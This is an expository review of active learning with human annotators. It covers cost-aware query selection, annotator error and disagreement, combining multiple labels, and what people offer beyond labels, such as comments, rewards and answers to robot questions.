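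Several groups proposed this rule independently in 2008, and some call it return on investment. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, write it as (benefit − cost) / cost. This equals benefit / cost − 1, so it ranks examples in the same order as benefit / cost. A ratio is more practical than subtracting cost from benefit because it doesn't require converting bits of entropy into seconds.

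The rule is useful even if the annotator will eventually label both examples, because the benefit comes sooner. Suppose the benefit of each example accumulates steadily while the annotator works on it. If the quick example comes first, the total benefit is 0.6 after 30 seconds and 1.5 after 150, and it averages 0.9 over the 150 seconds. If the slow example comes first, the total also reaches 1.5, but the average is only 0.6. Haertel and colleagues show that ordering examples by their ratio of benefit to cost gives the highest possible average under certain conditions. The most important are that the estimates of benefit and cost are proportional to the true values, and that the benefit of an example does not depend on which others are already labelled. The second condition often fails. If the four quick examples are nearly identical sentences, the model learns very little from the last three,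 and the combined benefit of all four is far below 2.4.

The program also has to predict how long each example will take to label. This is relatively easy when the work is visible in the example. In *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2018), specialists mark areas of bleeding on brain scans, and the longest labelling times were about a thousand times the shortest. The method predicts the time from the number of bleeding areas and the length of their outlines, using a formula fitted to only 61 timed scans. A new scan has no outlines yet, so the program measures the ones its own model predicts.

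Times for text are harder to predict. According to Haertel and colleagues, models from Settles, Craven and Friedland and from a later study explained about 30% to 40% of the variation. People differ so much in what slows them down that a model based only on the text will miss a good deal. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes an approach by Shilpa Arora and colleagues that adds facts about the annotator, such as whether they are a native English speaker, so that the program can estimate times for someone who has never been timed.

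Early results with the benefit-to-cost ratio were mixed. Settles, Craven and Friedland found that it did not outperform ordinary active learning on tasks that required labelling a sequence of words, though it helped with the simpler task of classifying sentences. Haertel and colleagues attributed the failures to how the program scored benefit. One common score is the probability that the model's best guess at the whole sequence is wrong. This probability is close to 1 for nearly all long sequences, because they have so many possible labellings. Dividing such similar scores by very different annotation times produces a ranking that depends mostly on time, so the program picks short sentences that contain little information.

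Suppose, for example, that the model gives its best guess a probability of 0.01 for sentence A and 0.05 for sentence B, and that labelling takes 100 seconds for A and 70 for B. If the program scores each sentence by its probability of error, the scores are 0.99 and 0.95. Dividing by time gives 0.0099 for A and 0.0136 for B, so the program chooses B. If it uses the negative natural logarithm of the best guess's probability, the scores are 4.6 and 3.0. Dividing by time gives 0.046 for A and 0.043 for B, so the program chooses A. Both methods rank A above B before the division, so a researcher who compared them without accounting for labelling time would see no difference.

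Haertel and colleagues tested this by simulating 20 tireless annotators who labelled parts of speech for 50 hours. When the program was given the true labelling times, even a rule that treated all sentences as equally informative beat random selection. When the program had to estimate the times during annotation, that rule did much worse than random selection, and the probability-of-error score did no better than random selection. Scores with more spread, including the logarithmic one, still saved time.

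This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Settles reports in his survey that dividing by cost could fail to beat random selection on several language tasks even with the true annotation times, whereas every score in the simulation succeeded with the true times. The simulation also covered only one task, and its annotators' times followed a formula of the same form as the one the program used to predict them, plus random noise. The program would not have this advantage with real annotators.

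### Two nurses and their clinical notes

Medical text is an obvious use for active learning because annotators need medical training and their time is expensive. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) asked two nurses to mark every medical problem, treatment and laboratory test in sentences from patients' notes. The active learner grouped sentences with similar content, found the groups with the highest average uncertainty, and asked about the most uncertain sentence in each. This was meant to spare the nurses from labeling several near-copies in a row. The learner retrained in the background while they worked, so they never had to wait for the next sentence.

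In simulation, this method reached an F1 score of 0.713 after about 7,200 words of labelled text, compared with 0.696 for random selection. Chen and colleagues chose that amount of text because they expected the nurses to label about one word per second for two hours. Each nurse then labelled randomly chosen sentences for two hours and, a week later, spent another two hours labelling sentences chosen by the active learner.

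| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, active | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Words per minute | 67.7 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |
| Items marked per minute | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Final F1 score | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Active learning produced a worse model for the first nurse and a better one for the second. Both nurses took about 11 seconds to annotate a random sentence and about 30 to annotate one selected by active learning, mostly because the selected sentences had more than twice as many words. The nurses also read the selected sentences more slowly, by 21% and 13%, but these sentences had more medical terms to mark per hundred words, and the number of terms they marked per minute hardly changed. The selected sentences therefore seem to have taken longer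 mainly because they had more words to read and more terms to mark, and there is little sign that each decision was harder.

The simulation could not show this because it gave both methods the same number of words. In two hours, the first nurse annotated 8,023 words from randomly chosen sentences but only 6,333 from selected ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra time the selected sentences took largely offset the extra information in them.

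The differences in the final scores, 0.014 and 0.009, are small for a single session per method, and either could be due to chance. Both nurses also used random selection first, so any benefit of practice would have favoured active learning. Still, they had already trained and practised for hours, and their speed and accuracy were fairly stable across the two weeks.

One remedy was to take annotation time into account when choosing sentences. Chen's doctoral thesis, *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, describes a version that saved one user up to about 26.5% of real annotation time. Wei, Chen and colleagues later estimated how long each sentence would take to label from its words and grammar, and used the estimate to help select sentences (*Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*, 2019). This reduced the time people needed by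 20.5% to 30.2% compared with random selection.

That is good evidence that active learning can save time with real annotators, but weaker evidence that the time estimates made the difference, because the annotators did not also use the earlier rule without them. In simulation, the new rule beat other active learning methods by up to 4.9% on a score that averages performance over the whole labelling period. Wei and colleagues say that users' tiredness, accuracy, and physical and mental condition noticeably affected how well the method worked, and a model based on words and grammar can't predict any of these.

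### A larger test at Google

The studies with nurses and linguists were small and controlled. *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Kagy, Kayadelen and colleagues, 2019) describes a live test at Google with a budget of 30,000 sentences. Annotators marked where each word ended in Thai text, which is written without spaces between words. Half of the sentences were chosen at random, and an active learner selected the other half from a pool of 1.4 million. It used a form of uncertainty sampling that looks for the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. Kagy and colleagues added a length penalty to keep it from favouring the longest sentences.

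Halfway through, the team replaced a simple model with a neural network, and a revision of the labelling rules changed labels in 40% of the sentences that annotators had already finished. The simple model had chosen the queries until then. It learned more from those sentences than from random ones, but a neural network trained on the same two sets did not. Once the neural network chose its own queries, it performed as well with 4,000 selected sentences as with 6,000 to 7,000 random ones, a reduction of 33% to 43%.

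Kagy and colleagues cannot say which change was responsible, because the changes happened at the same time. A mismatch between models is a likely cause, since Lowell and colleagues found that gains with one model may not carry over to another. Timing the queries would not show this problem. Labelled data often outlasts the model that selected it, and the hours an annotator spends on one model's doubtful cases may help the next model no more than hours spent on random ones.

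The savings at Google are measured in sentences, and the paper gives no annotation times. The length penalty makes it less likely that the selected sentences were much slower to label, but doesn't rule it out. Chance also had some effect on the annotators' workload. When Kagy and colleagues trained the neural network ten times on the same data, the average length of the sentences it would have chosen from one source ranged from 11.6 to 14.5 tokens.

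### What practitioners report

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent survey of people who use these methods. It collected answers from 144 researchers and practitioners in language processing between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents did not think large language models had removed the need for labels. Among those who had ever been short of labelled data, 94% agreed that a shortage was still a limiting factor in general, and only 30% considered synthetic data from generative models a viable solution for their own tasks.

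Sixty-three respondents had used active learning in their work, and 87% of them gave cheaper labels as a reason. Respondents described 33 projects since 2020 in which people answered the queries. They considered 91% of these projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67%. Uncertainty sampling was still by far the most common selection rule. Users most often named hard-to-annotate examples as an obstacle.

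Waiting seems to have become less of a problem. In the 2009 survey by Tomanek and Olsson, users complained about how long annotators waited for the model to retrain. In the newer survey, more than half of respondents would accept waiting a day between rounds. The projects probably organised the work so that annotators could do something else in the meantime.

Romberg and colleagues list uncertainty about savings among three barriers that the 2009 survey had already found, together with complicated set-up and inadequate tools. For the recent projects, 9% of respondents said one reason for disappointing results was that active learning had not reduced effort, and 9% cited inaccurate estimates of efficiency. Even so, 28 of the 33 said they would use active learning again. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers had written personally to about 600 people who had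 published on the subject.

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested eight selection methods with labels from real crowd workers and found that none was consistently the best across three datasets. But they measured cost by assigning each worker a price from 1 to 10 according to accuracy, so the results don't show how much annotation time each method required.

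A team that uses active learning can record its labelling hours, but to find out how many hours random selection would have taken, it has to label a second, random sample, as Google did with half of its 30,000 sentences. Most projects adopt active learning because they cannot label that many examples.

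## Why people answer queries wrongly or inconsistently

Logged response times don't measure how good the answers are. Researchers who call human answers "noisy" or "inconsistent" may mean that a person contradicts their own earlier answer, that two people disagree, or that an answer differs from an accepted truth. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice to measure self-contradiction, ask two people the same question to measure disagreement, and compare answers with a reference answer to measure error.

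Random mistakes and firm differences of opinion can produce the same level of disagreement. Suppose two annotators judge whether comments are offensive and agree on 68% of them. One possible explanation is that every comment has a correct label, and each annotator independently gets it right 80% of the time. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Another is that nobody makes mistakes, but on every comment 80% of people firmly hold one view and 20% the other. Two people picked at random then also agree 68% of the time. Repeating the questions would show which explanation is right, because annotators who make random mistakes would match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time, while annotators with firm views would always match them. A standard active learner never repeats a query, so its records can't be used to distinguish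 the two explanations.

Gruber and colleagues use the term "human label variation" only for plausible differences between answers, which they separate from mistakes. Both can occur in the same dataset, even on tasks that look objective, such as marking parts of speech. They also point out that researchers argue in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. One way to avoid this is to have annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid, a method Gruber and colleagues credit to Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

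Some apparent disagreements are only differences in wording. *Community-Guided Learning* (Peebles, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes how phone users label their own activities. People may call the same setting "work" or "office", and may use "dinner" for eating either at home or in a restaurant, although a phone's sensors record very different things in the two places.

### What the query shows

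People also answer wrongly because the query gives them too little information. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, tested which information helps. They identified five common features of queries in earlier systems: the amount of context, the level at which the query describes that context, the system's predicted answer, its uncertainty about that prediction, and a request for feedback.

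Amershi and colleagues report that people in two studies answered most accurately when the query included enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty. They rank the kinds of query but don't say how much accuracy improved. In the first study, people used a program that infers from sensor readings what a person is doing, and labelled recordings of their own physical activity. In the second, participants sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged from records of strangers' work whether those people could be interrupted.

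The two studies measured error against different standards of truth. People generally know whether they were walking or sitting. For the emails and the interruptions, Rosenthal and Dey compared participants' answers with users' own reports, so a stranger who filed a message in a sensible folder was wrong if its owner would have put it elsewhere. This kind of error is a disagreement with the person who has the authority to decide. Extra context can reduce it by showing the stranger how the owner thinks, which is different from making the item itself clearer.

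Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, had already studied the problem with robots. Goodwin (2012), in *Ask The Right Question*, summarises later experiments by the same three researchers with 48 Pittsburgh residents. A toy robot watched people build structures from children's blocks and asked for help identifying the blocks. Another robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. Participants were under time pressure and could ignore the robot. The researchers could check the answers against the actual shape of a block or location of a room.

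In both experiments, the same combination of information produced the most accurate answers, and it beat the combination that a group of specialists in human–robot interaction had expected to be best. The wording mattered, and people needed context to answer correctly. Goodwin also reports that people took more care when the robot expressed uncertainty, even though they did not seem to notice it. This fits poorly with the finding that queries work best without expressions of uncertainty. One guess is that people may treat "I'm not sure" as a request for help when a robot in front of them says it, but as clutter when it appears beside a record on a screen. The evidence for the effect is also thin, since it comes from a short blog post.

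### Does a prediction help people judge, or invite them to agree?

Showing people a prediction can raise their accuracy without improving their judgment. A person who accepted every prediction without looking would be as accurate as the system. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time unaided and, when shown a prediction, accepts it without thought in half of the cases. Their accuracy rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% if the predictions are right 90% of the time, and falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% if the predictions are right only half the time.

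The second case is the one that applies to active learning, because the model's suggestions are least reliable on the examples that uncertainty sampling picks. When the annotator accepts a suggestion without thought, the model also gets its own guess back as if it were new evidence. This may be why Baldridge and Palmer's non-expert linguist did badly when uncertainty sampling was combined with suggestions.

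A direct test would be to show people some wrong predictions on purpose and check whether they do worse than people who see none. An experiment with eyewitnesses came close to this. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes how interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. When a person asked the questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who had received no false information. When a small humanoid robot followed the same script, the false information had no effect, which Cindy Bethel, one of the researchers, called "a very big surprise".

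The result suggests that people do not automatically defer to a machine. However, the witnesses had seen the scene, whereas an annotator facing an obscure clause or an unfamiliar animal may have no answer of their own. The robot also had no reputation for being right. Rosenthal and Dey's finding supports showing predictions to people who know the material, but gives little support for showing them to novices in the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

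### Why selected queries may draw more errors

People may make more mistakes on the queries an active learner selects than on random ones, because examples that confuse a model often confuse people too. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of clear emails and 30% of borderline ones, and one email in ten is borderline. In a random sample, the error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.8%. If uncertainty sampling fills 80% of its queries with borderline emails, the error rate is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 24.4%, about five times as high, even though the annotators are just as careful. Checking their work on random emails would therefore badly underestimate their error rate on the selected queries.

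Hachey, Alex and Becker's *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* compared the answers of two annotators who had marked names and other entities in the same astronomy texts. On the text that active learning selected, the annotators agreed less often than usual and took longer per word. This held for different selection rules.

The study measured disagreement, which is not a direct measure of error. Selected passages may cause more slips, contain more cases where either answer is defensible, or simply contain more entities, which gives two people more chances to differ. All of these harm a learner that treats every label as the single truth.

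*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, 2022) describes a system that Meta uses to combine the judgments of many reviewers. Meta selects items for review partly by the score a classifier gives them, and the system models each reviewer's accuracy as varying with that score rather than as fixed.

Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) observe in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* that wrong labels may also cluster in particular regions of the data, because images that are hard to label tend to resemble one another. They studied learners with only a few labels per category, which often choose typical examples to represent their neighbours. Once an example has a label, the learner treats its neighbourhood as covered and chooses examples from other regions, so a single wrong label can misrepresent the whole neighbourhood.

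One remedy is for the learning program to check for suspicious labels between rounds of questions. In the simplest version, it trains several models on different parts of the labelled data and flags a label if fewer than half of the models agree with it. A flagged example no longer counts as covering its neighbourhood, so the program can ask about another example there. But if the region is hard for everyone, more questions there may bring more mistakes, so the program gives the neighbourhoods of flagged examples less priority as the estimated error rate rises. If 30% of labels are flagged, for instance, a neighbour of a flagged example counts as 0.7 of an uncovered one.

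The method improved several selection rules on standard image datasets, including in tests with labels changed at random. The researchers needed the extra adjustment because random changes do not cluster as human mistakes do. Shafir and colleagues note that few people have studied active learning with wrong labels.

### Asking several people

The obvious remedy for unreliable answers is to ask more people. If three people answer independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

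P(majority correct) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three people independently answer a query with two options, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so collecting three answers instead of one raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. Five answers raise it to 94.2%. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, so the extra answers gain nothing. At p = 0.4 it gives 0.352, which is worse than asking one person.

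Asking a third person only when the first two disagree produces the same majority as always asking three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. At 80% accuracy, the first two agree 68% of the time, so this procedure needs an average of 2.32 answers instead of 3.

Labelling each example several times is a good use of money if the learner would benefit more from accurate labels than from additional examples. If 20% of answers are wrong, a budget of 3,000 answers buys either 3,000 labelled examples with about 600 errors or, by taking the majority of three answers for each example, 1,000 examples with about 104 errors. Victor Sheng, Foster Provost and Panos Ipeirotis compared repeated labelling with labelling new examples in *Get Another Label?* (2008), using existing datasets whose labels they corrupted to imitate unreliable annotators. Repeated labelling often produced better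 models, though not always. It could be worthwhile even when labels were not especially cheap, and it generally worked best when the program chose which examples to label again.

To choose which examples to ask about again, Sheng and colleagues estimated the probability that the current majority answer is mistaken, which falls as votes accumulate. They explain why choosing the examples whose votes have the highest entropy fails. Five votes split 3 to 2 have the same entropy as 1,000 votes split 600 to 400, but only the larger set leaves almost no doubt about which answer has majority support. A rule based on entropy would therefore keep requesting labels for an example that is already settled.

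The arithmetic also holds only if people err independently. Suppose one example in ten is so misleading that everyone gets it wrong, and each annotator independently gets eight-ninths of the rest right. Each is still 80% accurate, but a majority vote of three is only about 87% accurate, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%. Showing all the annotators the same wrong prediction could cause such shared mistakes.

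Annotators also differ in skill, and a simple majority ignores this. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, one person who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five who are right 60% of the time. The first person's answer gives odds of 9 to 1, and the five together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. Nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, estimate them from the answers. In their model, an annotator with skill a labels an image of easiness b correctly with probability

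P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)).

An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an image with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. The program starts with provisional labels, estimates skill and easiness from how well people's answers match those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the skilled annotators, and repeats. This works well if the majority is usually right, but if most people share a misconception, the program will give low skill estimates to the few who answer correctly.

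### Choosing whom to ask

A program that can estimate people's reliability can use the estimate to decide what to ask and whom. In *Proactive Learning* (2008), Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell had the learner choose an example and an answerer together. They considered an answerer who sometimes declines, one who sometimes answers wrongly, and one whose price varies with the example. The learner weights the value of a label by the probability of obtaining it from a given answerer, and accounts for the price.

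When a program weighs accuracy against price, it should count only the accuracy above chance. Suppose a specialist who is always right charges 5, and a student charges 1 but is right 90% of the time on ordinary examples and 50% on hard ones. The student is the better buy for ordinary examples. On hard examples with two possible labels, the student's answers are no better than guessing and aren't worth buying at any price. Dividing total accuracy by price would wrongly favor the student on these hard examples, with a score of 0.5 against the specialist's 0.2.

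To learn where an answerer is unreliable, the program first groups similar examples and asks about a typical one from each group. It then assumes that the answerer will do about as well on similar examples. This uses up queries, and it works only if people are about equally reliable on examples that the program treats as similar. Donmez and Carbonell tested the method with simulated answerers, so their results don't show whether this is true of real people. Their scheme nevertheless drops three assumptions about the oracle at once: that it is always available, that it is always right, and that every query costs the same.

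### When both answers are legitimate

Majority voting and selecting reliable annotators both assume that each example has one correct answer. If 40% of readers find a comment offensive, a randomly chosen annotator reports that view 40% of the time, but a majority of three reports it only 35.2% of the time. With enough annotators, the majority almost never reports it. A program that weights people by how often they match the majority will also give less weight to those who consistently hold a minority view, as if they were careless.

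Gruber and colleagues argue that in such cases the learner should predict the distribution of opinions instead of a single label. A second answer about the same comment can then be informative even if the first was sincere, and it matters whom the program asks. They describe work by Michiel van der Meer and colleagues that chooses annotators to represent a range of views, whereas proactive learning would look for the annotator most likely to be right.

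A selection rule by Connor Baumler and colleagues takes disagreement among annotators into account. Before active learning begins, the program learns to predict how much annotators will disagree about an example. It then asks about the examples where this prediction differs most from the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives each of two comments a 0.5 probability of being offensive, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If the program predicts that annotators will split evenly on the first, the gap is zero because the model's uncertainty matches their disagreement. If it predicts a 95% to 5% split on the second, the expected entropy is 0.29 bits and the gap is 0.71 bits, so it asks about the second. The drawback is that the method first needs a set of examples with several labels each.

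None of this shows whether a particular unusual answer is a mistake or a minority opinion. Gruber and colleagues find that most methods treat either all variation as error or all of it as legitimate. They see some promise in using language models as annotators, because a model can return a distribution of answers, while a person usually gives one label. But they consider the reliability of these models an open question, and checking a predicted distribution still requires answers from many people.

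## What people offer when they may say more than a label

A label records a person's answer but not the reason for it. Several researchers let people say more and recorded what they offered. People usually had plenty to say, but it did not always help the program learn.

### Free comments on an email classifier

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, asked 13 students with no background in computer science to correct a program that sorted emails into folders. The 122 emails came from the account of an employee at the energy company Enron, who had filed them under Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. The students worked with pens and printouts because the researchers expected people to comment more freely on something that looked unfinished. Each email came with the folder the program had chosen and an explanation, which was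 either the rule behind the choice, the words that had counted for and against it, or a similar email from the same folder. Each student spent 15 minutes with each kind of explanation.

Under the heading "People Naturally Want to Provide More Than Just Data Labels", Amershi and colleagues report that this produced about 500 pieces of feedback. That figure appears to be the total number of remarks the researchers categorised, 499, which includes 94 remarks of approval and 41 of confusion. Another 100 criticised an explanation without proposing anything better. Only 161 suggested a change, though that is still about 12 per student in 45 minutes. But the researchers had asked the students to help make the predictions as good as possible, so the study shows what people can offer on request, not how much they would volunteer while trying to get through their own email.

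Stumpf and colleagues then sorted the suggestions and criticisms by the change each would require, which gave 331 entries.

| Kind of change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change a word's importance | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise a web address |
| Combine words | 5% | Look for a first and last name together |
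| Use links between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Allow rules that contain "not" |

People's suggestions depended partly on the kind of explanation they saw. Explanations that listed words prompted 69% of the suggestions about importance, and those that showed a similar email prompted 63% of the suggestions to combine words.

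Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use 27% of the suggestions without major changes, and another 24% if the program had some common-sense knowledge of which words belong to which topics. The rest needed new research. One student said that an email belonged in Enron News because it came from the company's chairman. That is a good reason, but a program that processes only the words of one message has no information about who the chairman is. The students overruled the program on 28% of the emails and, judging by how the owner had filed them, were wrong in about a fifth of those cases.

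*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) next put the students' suggestions about individual words and their importance into a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word in a message. If a student had rejected a word, the classifier ignored it. If a student had stressed a word, the classifier had to count it as evidence for the student's folder, and as stronger evidence than the ten most informative words the student had not picked. For comparison, another version of the classifier received only the students' corrected folders. The researchers tested both versions on 371 new emails from two of the folders.

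The comments made the classifier less accurate than it was with labels alone. Its accuracy was on average 5% lower with comments from the word-list explanations and about 3% lower with comments from the similar-email explanations. The word-list comments lowered accuracy for ten of the 13 students.

Stumpf and colleagues found several reasons. Students tended to name the most obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned from the labels. Some named so few of the words the classifier considered that its decisions hardly changed. In other cases the constraints forced the classifier into poor settings. A word that is enough to classify one email may be a weak clue across several hundred, and a rule that ranks it above the ten best clues then makes the classifier worse.

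This was a small test, with at most 11 commented emails per student and one way of turning comments into constraints. The researchers also tried another method with the same comments, and concluded from the whole series of experiments that such collaboration is feasible. The result still shows that a sincere and sensible comment can make a particular algorithm perform worse.

### Rewards used as instructions

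People also put extra information into channels that designers intended for something else. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. Some researchers have let a person give the rewards, assuming that each reward expresses the person's judgment of what the program has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined this assumption with a simulated robot in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Thomaz and Breazeal continued the work in *Teachable robots* (2008).

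In the 2008 experiment, people taught a simulated cook to bake a cake. They gave rewards by dragging the mouse one way for praise and the other for criticism, with longer drags giving larger rewards. They could also attach a reward to an object to show that the feedback was about that object. The experimenters told them they could not tell the cook what to do next.

People nevertheless rewarded objects that they wanted the cook to use, such as an empty bowl within its reach, according to Amershi and colleagues. The person meant "pick up the bowl", but the algorithm treated the reward as feedback on what the cook had just done. If the cook has just put down a spoon and is facing the bowl, a reward for the bowl teaches it to put down spoons.

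Thomaz and Breazeal responded by changing both the interface and the algorithm so that people could guide the next action, and the cook learned significantly better. This guidance is easy for a learner to use because it narrows the next choice to actions that involve one object. It is most useful when people can see what the learner is about to do. The MIT Media Lab project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends that a learner show this, for instance by looking at the object it is about to use.

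*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) reports that in informal tests of TAMER, a method in which a program learns only from a human trainer's judgments, people also sometimes gave feedback on actions that had not happened yet. Amershi and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people teaching a simulated unmanned aircraft could choose between demonstrating, giving examples of a concept, and giving feedback. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally used it after they had taught in some other way.

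The balance of praise and criticism in people's rewards also differs from what the algorithm assumes. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people gave much more praise than criticism, and Knox and Stone confirmed this in 2012. The surplus of praise can teach a program to avoid its goal. Suppose a trainer is guiding a simulated frog to water and gives it an average of one point per step to show that it is doing well and should carry on. The session ends when the frog reaches the water, so it earns ten points if it gets there in ten steps but 100 if it wanders about for 100 steps. An algorithm that maximises the total will learn to stay away from the water. One remedy was to have programs pursue only immediate reward. Knox and Stone later designed an algorithm that could learn from people's rewards over the long term without learning to avoid the goal.

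### Questions people ask and questions they answer easily

A designer who doesn't want to interpret free comments can have the learner ask richer questions instead. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three types of question. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the teacher to perform the task from there. In a feature query, it asks whether or how some property of the task matters, such as the height from which to pour.

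The researchers suspected that the questions people normally ask would be easy to answer, so they first watched people learn. Twelve participants saw videos of four tasks, each demonstrated twice. The tasks were disguised versions of everyday ones, such as stacking coloured circles instead of making a sandwich, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The participants asked the experimenter questions and then performed each task themselves.

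Participants asked about 41 questions each in 25 minutes: 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most feature queries asked whether a property mattered, had to have a certain value, or could have that value. Only one in ten feature queries asked openly what the value could be, and 81% of all questions were yes-or-no questions.

These figures describe what people ask, which may not be what a robot most needs to know. The participants could replay the videos whenever they liked, so they had little reason to request another demonstration. They had to ask at least three questions per task, and they knew the researchers wanted ideas for robots. The category was also broad, because it included any general question about an aspect of the task.

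In the second experiment, 18 people taught Simon, the robot from the 2010 study, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. They moved its arm through each task twice and then invited its questions, as most teachers had preferred to do in 2010. Simon asked two label queries about the cereal, two demonstration queries about the salt and two feature queries about the drink. At the end, the teachers ranked the three types of query.

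| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked smartest (of 18 people) | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked most informative for Simon | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Seconds Simon took to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds people took to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Of the three rankings, only the one for smartness was statistically significant. People said that the feature queries were more abstract and that these queries showed Simon understood the task's constraints. The rankings for ease suggest a preference for label queries, but chance would produce differences like these about one time in five.

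The answering times overstate the speed advantage of label queries for two reasons. First, a few people did not understand a feature query, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average answering time for feature queries falls from 7.2 seconds to 4.1. Second, the answering times leave out the time for asking, and Simon had to act out an entire movement to ask a label query. With that time included, label and feature queries took the teacher about equally long, at 17.4 and 16.7 seconds, while a demonstration query took 31.4 seconds.

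Cakmak and Thomaz wrote all the queries in advance and Simon did not learn from the answers, so the experiment can't show which type teaches a robot most. Simon also asked each type in only one task, so people who found the cereal task easy may have attributed that to the type of question. Label queries may still reveal movements that demonstrations miss. One of Simon's two cereal queries showed a valid way of pouring that no teacher had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to move into that position. But when the answer is no, the robot does not learn which part of the movement was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that it perform the task in short pieces and ask after each one.

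Seventeen of the 18 people answered label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for feature queries. Some did not trust Simon to understand anything longer. But a yes or no sometimes left out something important. One person felt unable to give either answer when asked whether it was all right to pour from different heights, because "it depended". Another said yes to a question about the cereal, then wrote on the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box, so a robot that stored the yes would have learned a rule that its teacher knew was false for a half-empty box.

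People may answer a question quickly because it is clear or because they have given up on explaining the conditions, so a short answering time can be a bad sign. Visitors to Guillory and Bilmes's film website had the same problem when they wanted to answer "Maybe" but couldn't. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can interpret "sometimes" and "possibly".

A later project provides some of the evidence about learning that this study lacks. Robohub's *A faster way to teach a robot* describes a method in which people point out the parts of a scene that could change without affecting the task, much like answering a series of feature queries. In three simulations, robots learned faster and needed fewer demonstrations with this method than with other techniques.

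### Asking about words as well as documents

Feature queries suit text particularly well because the features are words, which people already understand. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) presents DUALIST, a system that asks about words and documents on the same screen. It shows two documents on the left for the user to label or skip, and lists words on the right in one column per category. A user sorting baseball messages from hockey messages can click on "plate" and "pitcher" in the baseball column, or type in a word that the program has not suggested.

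Both kinds of answer affect the same quantity, which is the probability that a word appears in a given category. DUALIST uses naive Bayes and estimates this probability from counts:

P(word | category) = (starting count + observed count) / total for all words.

The observed count is the number of times the word occurs in documents the user has put in the category. The starting count is 1 for an ordinary word, so no word has a probability of zero. If the user has linked the word to the category, the starting count is 1 + α, and Settles set α to 50. A click on a word therefore adds as much to its count as 50 more occurrences in labelled documents.

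Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the user has not labelled any documents. Every word has a probability of 1/1,000 in both categories. The user then clicks on "inning" in the baseball column. Its probability in baseball rises to 51/1,050, or about 0.049, and stays at 0.001 in hockey. One occurrence of "inning" in a message now counts about 49 to 1 in favour of baseball, before the program considers the other words. As the user labels more documents, the word counts from those documents grow and the fixed bonus of 50 matters less.

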